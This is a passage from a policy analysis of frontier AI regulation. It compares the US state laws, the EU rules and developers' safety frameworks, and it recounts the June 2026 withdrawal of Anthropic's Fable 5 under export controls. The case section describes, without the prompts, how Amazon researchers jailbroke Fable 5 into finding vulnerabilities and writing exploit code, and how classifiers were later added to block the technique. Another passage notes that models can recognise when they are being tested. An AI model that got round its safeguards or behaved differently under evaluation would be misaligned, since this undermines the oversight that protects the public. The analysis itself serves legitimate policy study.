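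Illinois's law kept the mandatory audits that California and New York had dropped, so state legislatures can pass requirements that go beyond disclosure.

### How the explanations rank

The table ranks the explanations by how well each would have predicted what happened after the veto.

| Explanation | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Federal bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What the texts required | Right: no ban, and signed | Right: signed on condition that the ban came out | Mostly right: no ban, but audits survived | Does not explain the delay |
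| 2. Delegation | Right, but hard to separate from mildness | Partly right | Right, for the same reason as SB 53 | Does not explain the delay |
| 3. Procedure | No help: same procedure as SB 1047, opposite result | Helps explain the bargain with Hochul | Little help | Right: many points at which a bill can die |
| 4. Timing | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right so far |
| 5. Bundling | Wrong: passed as a separate bill | Wrong, for the same reason | Wrong, for the same reason | Wrong: a 269-page package did not pass |
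| 6. Federalism | Wrong: signed despite the threat | Wrong, for the same reason | Wrong, for the same reason | Wrong: Congress can legislate for the whole market but has not |

The federal bills are the hardest case for the top-ranked explanation. Apart from more frequent audits, the duties in the June 2026 draft were broadly similar to those that three states had already enacted, and the main dispute was over what the states would lose in return. Dropping a ban on release may be necessary for a frontier law to pass, but it is not enough. Utah's bill also failed, even though it closely resembled SB 53.

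Procedure and strictness are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Wiener wrote SB 53 knowing that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so the governor's power shaped the new bill before it reached him. In Brussels, negotiators dropped the most demanding ideas during the talks because they had to satisfy three institutions. A California state senator can take a strict bill much further before anyone with a veto has to decide on it.

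Only four frontier laws have passed, which is too few to decide between the six explanations, the developers' location and their fear of liability. The four laws are also not independent. New York and Illinois followed California's text, so the three state laws are closer to one repeated success than to three separate tests. SB 53 dropped several of SB 1047's provisions at once, so nobody can tell which change won Newsom's signature. His personal judgement may also have mattered more than a general explanation can account for. He leaves office in January 2027, and his successor's decision on a new bill with a ban on release would be a better test than any case so far.

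## Can transparency and process duties hold back a release without a ban?

The EU AI Act and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois rely mostly on duties to publish, assess and report. The state laws do not ban the release of dangerous models, and the EU AI Act has no express ban. These duties could still hold back a release in five ways. A state can enforce a developer's published promises. A developer that must write down its risk assessment may find a reckless launch harder to justify. Incident reports and whistleblowers can alert officials. Courts can use published safety practices to judge whether a developer was careless, and auditors can check whether its claims are true. All five depend heavily on choices that these laws leave to the developer.

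### Promises specific enough to break

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it releases a model without the safeguards it promised to put in place first. This can deter a release only if the promise is specific enough for a breach to be clear, the attorney general learns of it, and the consequences are serious for the developer. A $1 million penalty is small for a large developer, so the publicity probably matters more.

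Most of the promises have been vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Area | Median score | Highest score | Score for combining every company's best practices |
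|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing decisions | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **54%** |

These scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which favours strict enforcement and helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They chose an aspirational standard. They also graded documents rather than conduct, and checked whether a commitment existed but not whether it was good. A company could therefore score well on thresholds it had set far too high.

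On individual criteria, ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but none reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. They explained who decides much better than what would make them refuse. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they wrote about pausing, and an attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to consider something. OpenAI's leadership also kept the right to accept any remaining risk.

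The Future of Life Institute found that some of these frameworks had become fuller by summer 2026, though some still lacked numerical thresholds. New York may also get more detail than California. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to insist on that detail.

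Simple promises should be easier to enforce. In 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by launch day, so one that did this today would risk a penalty.

### Thresholds that a company can move

A developer can also change a commitment before it becomes inconvenient to keep. Under SB 53, the developer must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define what counts as a good justification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

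Stelling and colleagues followed two companies whose frameworks changed during the study. One was xAI, whose February 2025 draft set specific capability thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded in cyberattack tests. The final version, published that August, omitted the thresholds. xAI broke no binding promise, since the earlier text was a draft, but a threshold cannot restrain a company that removes it after a model exceeds it.

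Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer. One had applied to a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". Neither company gave a clear reason for its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether they reflected new knowledge or lower standards.

Some frameworks contain a race clause, which relaxes a promise when competitors go ahead. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. If two companies each hold back a model that could help with a cyberattack, and a third company releases a similar one, neither of the first two models is unique any longer, and each would add little to the existing danger.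 Both companies could then release their models without breaking their frameworks.

The case for race clauses is that a careful company may lose its market without making anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage developers whose competitors take fewer precautions. This is a fair concern for a single company acting alone, but a law that requires each company to follow its own framework also enforces the race clause in it, so it does nothing to solve the competition problem. A common legal limit would at least bind every developer it covers.

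Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how far a company can retreat from its commitments. It began as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By May 2025 it included a clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3, which removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, it published extensive reasons.

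SB 53 had been in force for less than two months and could not have prevented this change. It may not have applied to the changed document. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", presumably to satisfy the new law. Stelling and colleagues considered the older policy more comprehensive. A developer with two documents can argue that only the compliance document is binding. California could answer that both documents meet the law's definition of a framework, which covers documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

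Once a state can penalise a company for breaking its promises, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove the firmest ones. However, the timing does not show that Anthropic dropped the pledge because of SB 53.

### What officials would learn before a launch

A written risk assessment can restrain a company even if no official reads it before the model is released, because the staff who sign it know that a court, a journalist or a legislator may see it later. SB 53 strengthens this effect by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer risks breaking the law if it advertises a model as harmless after its own tests found otherwise.

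But the developer usually designs the tests, runs them and summarises the results. A company that tests carelessly may honestly report that it found nothing. Bengio and colleagues warn that even careful tests could miss dangerous capabilities, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Outside testers could help, but none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had promised to let such testers publish their findings without interference.

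Incident reports will seldom hold back a first release, because most reportable incidents under SB 53 involve harm that has already happened. They are more likely to affect the next model or prompt a withdrawal. According to AGORA's text of the law, California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Sharing them with the federal government could matter because the office has no power under SB 53 to stop a release, while the federal government showed in June 2026 that it could restrict access to a model through export controls.

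A whistleblower can warn officials before anyone is hurt, even if the developer has complied with its framework. For the warning to delay a launch, the employee must be willing to risk their career, and an official must have the power to act quickly. SB 53 lets a court issue urgent orders to protect the employee from retaliation, but it provides no similar order against the release itself.

### Courts, auditors and the lesson of tobacco

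California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both leave existing legal remedies in place, so victims of a disaster could still sue a developer for negligence. They could point to safeguards that other developers had published and argue that the defendant should have used them. The threat of such a lawsuit might make a company delay a release. But the victims would have to show that the model contributed to their injury, and the RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was to blame.

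Published practice is also a poor standard if the whole industry does badly. If most frameworks omit a safeguard, a developer can argue that omitting it was normal, though a court may reject that argument.

Bommasani and colleagues expect companies to benefit from openness, because sound, independently verified practices would reduce their exposure to lawsuits. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may also create legal exposure, but regard that exposure as part of what makes a framework useful. A company's lawyers may instead advise it to promise less. How much companies commit to probably depends on whether regulators accept vague frameworks.

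Bommasani and colleagues use the history of tobacco to show the uses and limits of disclosure. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Weaker federal rules also displaced some states' efforts to do more.

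Litigation eventually forced tobacco companies to disclose their internal documents. In 1998 the four largest settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The lawsuits made the companies pay heavily for concealment, but not until more than four decades after the early studies, and cigarettes stayed on sale throughout.

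This case history does not show what disclosure rules achieve in general. Bommasani and colleagues chose it to illustrate an argument, and they concede that the effects of transparency are often diffuse and hard to measure. It does support their view that disclosure needs independent verification, since the 1966 rule required companies to print a warning but not to reveal what they knew.

An audit can delay a release only if it takes place beforehand and examines the danger itself. Illinois's annual audits may come months after a release. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that mandate could confirm that the right executive had signed the risk assessment without checking whether the assessment was correct.

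### A threshold crossed a week before launch

Suppose a large developer covered by all these rules, including the EU's Code of Practice, plans to launch a model in California, New York and Europe on 15 March 2027. On 8 March, its testers find that the model can guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon. Under the company's framework, this capability crosses a danger threshold and requires a stronger filter, which will take another three weeks to build.

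Under SB 53, launching on time would break the company's framework if the promise about the filter is firm. But the company could amend the framework on 9 March, launch on 15 March and publish the amendment and its justification as late as 8 April. The attorney general could argue that the previously published version still applied at launch, and the statute does not clearly settle the question. The company would not have to report the test result as an incident, because crossing a threshold is not on the law's list of reportable incidents. It would have to summarise the result in its launch-day report, although it could redact details to protect public safety.

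The RAISE Act leads to nearly the same result, though it adds a formal condition for release. A large developer may not deploy a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. However, the New York State Senate's text says the statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a dangerous test result would not make it invalid. The new office decides what else the form must contain and might ask about safety, but a developer could object that this turns registration into licensing.

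The Code is stricter, because a signatory may not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable. The company could call the risk acceptable without the filter, but it would have to defend that conclusion to the AI Office after its own framework had required the filter. Otherwise it must delay the model, restrict it or find another safeguard. The company could still launch in the United States on 15 March.

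SB 1047 would have prohibited the launch if the risk was unreasonable, and the company's own test would have been strong evidence that it was. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release, but might not have known about the test. Inside Global Tech notes that developers would have had up to 30 days after a model's first use or release to submit their compliance statement, which contained the risk assessment. A test result was not one of the bill's reportable incidents either, so even the ban might have depended on a whistleblower.

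| Rules | Launch on 15 March without the filter | Notice of the test result | Strongest official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Allowed if the framework permits it; disputed after a last-minute amendment | Public summary by launch day | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act | As in California, with a current disclosure statement | Public summary by launch day | Penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
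| EU Code, with the AI Act | Only if the company can justify the risk as acceptable | Model Report to the AI Office by launch day, with a possible short extension for the full version | Restriction or recall, and a fine based on turnover |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | **Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable** | Up to 30 days after first use or release | Court order against the release |

In practice, the company might well wait under any of these rules, because the launch would slip by only two weeks and the alternative is to announce a product together with a finding that it can help people make chemical weapons. If the filter needed a year and a competitor was about to launch, the embarrassment would matter much less compared with the lost business. Disclosure is therefore most likely to hold back a release when the company would lose little by waiting.

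### Preparing for a later ban

The best defence of process duties is that a ban would not work without them. A regulator that wants to prohibit dangerous releases needs to know who is building frontier models, how to measure the danger and what evidence would persuade a court. Bommasani and colleagues argue that seeing developers' safety practices helps a government decide whether it must intervene further. In the mature system of pesticide regulation, officials evaluate toxicity studies, re-evaluate products as the science changes and can grant conditional approvals.

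The state laws build some of this capacity. New York will have a register of developers and an office that those developers pay for. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. From 2028, the office must report every year on incidents and recommend changes to the law. California's Department of Technology must annually recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model, starting by January 2027.

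The scores for safety frameworks also support this defence. Even a company that combined every competitor's best practices would score only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk, against 75 per cent for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance from older industries, while good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. To apply a ban that depends on an "unreasonable" risk, judges would have to decide how much risk is unreasonable, which the developers' own specialists have not managed to do.

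Yet legislators would have to pass another law to turn this capacity into authority, and companies could object that their existing duties prove they are already regulated. Tobacco companies benefited from weak federal rules that blocked stronger state ones, and the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act could have had a similar effect. The case for a disclosure law is therefore much stronger if the law leaves room for stricter rules than if it blocks them.

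The effect of these duties also depends on whether officials receive useful information. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of incidents starting in January 2027. Because SB 53 counts few events as incidents when nobody was hurt, a summary with no incidents would be weak evidence that the models were safe, and legislators could easily mistake it for a reason to do nothing more.

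## What has stopped or delayed the release of a frontier model so far?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch. The government relied on export control law, which governs goods, software and technical knowledge sent abroad. Two weeks later, White House officials asked OpenAI to narrow a launch, and it did. By early December 2026, no frontier AI statute, European or American, was known to have had a comparable effect.

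### The model Anthropic kept back

In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because the model could combine the software flaws it found into working attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms, so they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. About 40 more American software companies received access after consultation with US security agencies.

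Anthropic seems to have chosen the first limits itself, but officials became more involved as access grew. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China.

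A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. That counts as deployment restraint, although it affected only one customer.

### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners. The main difference was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would probably reach only something harmless.

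The US government knew the launch was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

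Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. He repeated it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking skills of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

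An administration official and a source at Anthropic describe 12 June differently. The official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" but provided no further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

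According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the Commerce Secretary required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. This included foreigners inside the United States, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home country, known as a "deemed export". The letter did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check its users' nationality in real time and the rule also covered its own foreign employees.

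### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argued that the Amazon report had revealed nothing special about Fable 5. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people normally ask when defending software.

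Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and had shown Moussouris the report. Still, the claim is specific, and other researchers with the report could check it by giving the same code to the same models. The government published no competing analysis.

Officials may still have had reason to worry, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and only the safeguards kept Mythos-level hacking skills from the public. A gap in those safeguards was more alarming than the same gap in a weaker model, even if the first people to find it got nothing serious out of the model. An administration official told Axios that models below the level of Mythos did not pose a national security threat, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

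The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Fortune (2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives. The administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic responded with two lawsuits.

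That history made it reasonable to suspect that the administration was singling Anthropic out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation, although OpenAI was treated much more gently.

### An export without anything leaving

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company privately that it now needs a licence. According to Lawfare, the requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Lutnick's letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

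The order's legal basis was weak in at least two places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg had published. The letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order cut off nearly every foreigner in the world, including people in countries outside that set, such as Canada. The letter also did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

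The second problem is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. For people inside the United States, the rule applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the model's parameters or code. The department previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. But the Harvard essay points out that engineers can also slowly reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. The essay's argument is persuasive as a reading of the regulations, though national security cases often depend on how far a judge will defer to the government.

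On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the directive. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That reasoning justifies a short emergency stop, but it assumes that somebody will settle the merits, and the Fable dispute ended in a negotiated deal instead.

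### Fast, and unexplained

The government went from Jassy's warning to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day, and none of the frontier AI laws could reliably have worked that quickly. Even under SB 1047, California would have needed a court order, and the European Commission gained its emergency powers only in August. If Fable 5 had really let anybody carry out Mythos-level attacks, that difference in speed would have mattered a great deal.

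The missing explanation made the problem harder to fix. According to press accounts collected by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security specialists consider impossible for any current model. Anthropic had said so at the launch. A company can repair a specific defect in days, but it cannot meet a standard that officials have not stated or that no model could pass. Other developers learned only that they might lose a product over a jailbreak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that the department publicly identify the threat and the steps that would resolve it.

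Secrecy also makes it impossible to say whether the shutdown prevented any harm. Nobody has publicly identified an attack that it stopped. But it disrupted companies that had built Fable 5 into their software and lost access overnight, including those using it to find flaws in their own code.

Anthropic still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took much the same view and told MeriTalk that such decisions needed protection from "impulse and political favoritism".

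### The price of coming back

Technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press quotes the government's letter, which removed the licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after about 18 days offline.

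Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the original shutdown is harder to understand.

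The new classifier dealt with one technique, so it did little to stop users from finding other routes to Mythos-level skills, if that was what officials feared. The government may have cared more about Anthropic's commitments. The company promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell them about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, describes such commitments as given in exchange for lifting the controls.

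These promises were only nominally voluntary. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products at will. Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no American statute requires approval for a frontier model.

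Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. A scale like this could have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June, if someone other than the developer had done the scoring.

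### The order that promised no licences

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which took the opposite approach. According to BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, he had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

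According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a framework under which developers could volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it gives no authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

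The Fable directive did not strictly contradict this, because it rested on a different law. But a developer reading the order on 2 June would have concluded that it could launch without permission, and by 12 June there was one developer that could not launch without it.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that the voluntary route was also less voluntary than it looked. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. It wrote in its announcement, reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), that it began this way "at their request".

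OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). Officials had cited no legal power and threatened no penalty. The launch still meets the test for deployment restraint, because OpenAI said a government request led it to start with a small group. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company expected a broad release within weeks, so the request may have caused only a short delay.

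The Fable directive probably played a part. Anthropic's models were still offline when the White House approached OpenAI, so OpenAI would have known that refusing could have similar consequences. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the Fable case had told Axios two weeks earlier.

The 30-day window need not delay a launch if a developer shares the model while its staff are still finishing their work. However, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and still received the request. Early access gives officials time to find a problem and ask for restrictions.

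Outsiders may struggle to count such cases in future. The blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. On 9 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still asking the president to publish it. If both the framework and the threshold stay secret, the public will learn of a delay caused by testing only if the company or an official chooses to disclose it.

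### Europe: no known order, and some older delays

Europeans also lost access to Fable 5 in June, because of an order from the US government. By early December the Commission had announced no order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can answer the Commission's requests for information without changing or withdrawing a product.

Companies had already delayed or withdrawn AI products in Europe under other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and an age check. In June 2024 Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Apple was in dispute with the Commission over that law, so its explanation needs some caution. The features also did not depend on a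 frontier model of Apple's own. The AI Act's duties for GPAI developers began after both events, so they cannot have caused either one.

The Act may still have caused delays that nobody outside the companies noticed. For example, the Code of Practice requires signatories to finish a safety framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, so a signatory that starts late could have to postpone its release. The company would probably announce a later date without mentioning the framework.

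### The cases by cause

| Cause | Case | Effect on the release | Deployment restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI statute | None known under the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 | None known | No |
| Other law: privacy | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Offline for about four weeks | **Yes** |
| Other law: competition | Apple Intelligence in the EU, from 2024 | Postponed | Probably, if Apple's explanation is right |
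| Executive directive under export control law | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Both withdrawn worldwide; Fable 5 returned after about 18 days with tighter safeguards | **Yes** |
| Official request | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Preview limited to about 20 companies | **Yes**, though perhaps for only a few weeks |
| Official request | One telecommunications company's access to Mythos, spring 2026 | Access ended | **Yes**, for one customer |
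| Company decision | Mythos, April 2026 | First release limited to 12 partners | No |
| Company decision | Fable 5's original safeguards, June 2026 | Many hacking-related requests blocked | No |

The Tech Portal reported that only vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5 after 1 July, although the export controls no longer applied. Anthropic had always meant to limit the model to a small group, but it was also coordinating with the government over whom to add. It is unclear whether Anthropic's own plan or the government restricted access more.

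### Did any law shape the companies' own decisions?

SB 53, a frontier AI statute, could partly explain Anthropic's caution with Mythos in April. The law had been in force for three months, so if Anthropic's framework required it to limit such a model, breaking that promise would have risked a penalty.

European law is less likely to have influenced Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. A developer worried mainly about the AI Act would have launched the model in the United States and kept it out of Europe, but Anthropic also withheld it from the American public. Californian law is harder to rule out this way because it applies where the company is based.

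The best evidence that SB 53 affected a release would be a document dated before the launch, such as a plan for wide release that changed after lawyers raised the law, or minutes in which staff gave it as their reason. If two developers had models of similar ability and only the one with a firm promise in its framework delayed its release, that would also suggest that the enforceable promise mattered. Timing is weaker evidence, because in 2026 new laws, new capabilities and pressure from the White House all arrived within months of each other.

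Anthropic said it limited Mythos because the model's hacking skills were dangerous, and that reason is enough to explain the decision without any law. In later cases, the AI Office could test such an explanation better than outsiders, because it could compare a signatory's full safety framework with the documents behind a release decision.
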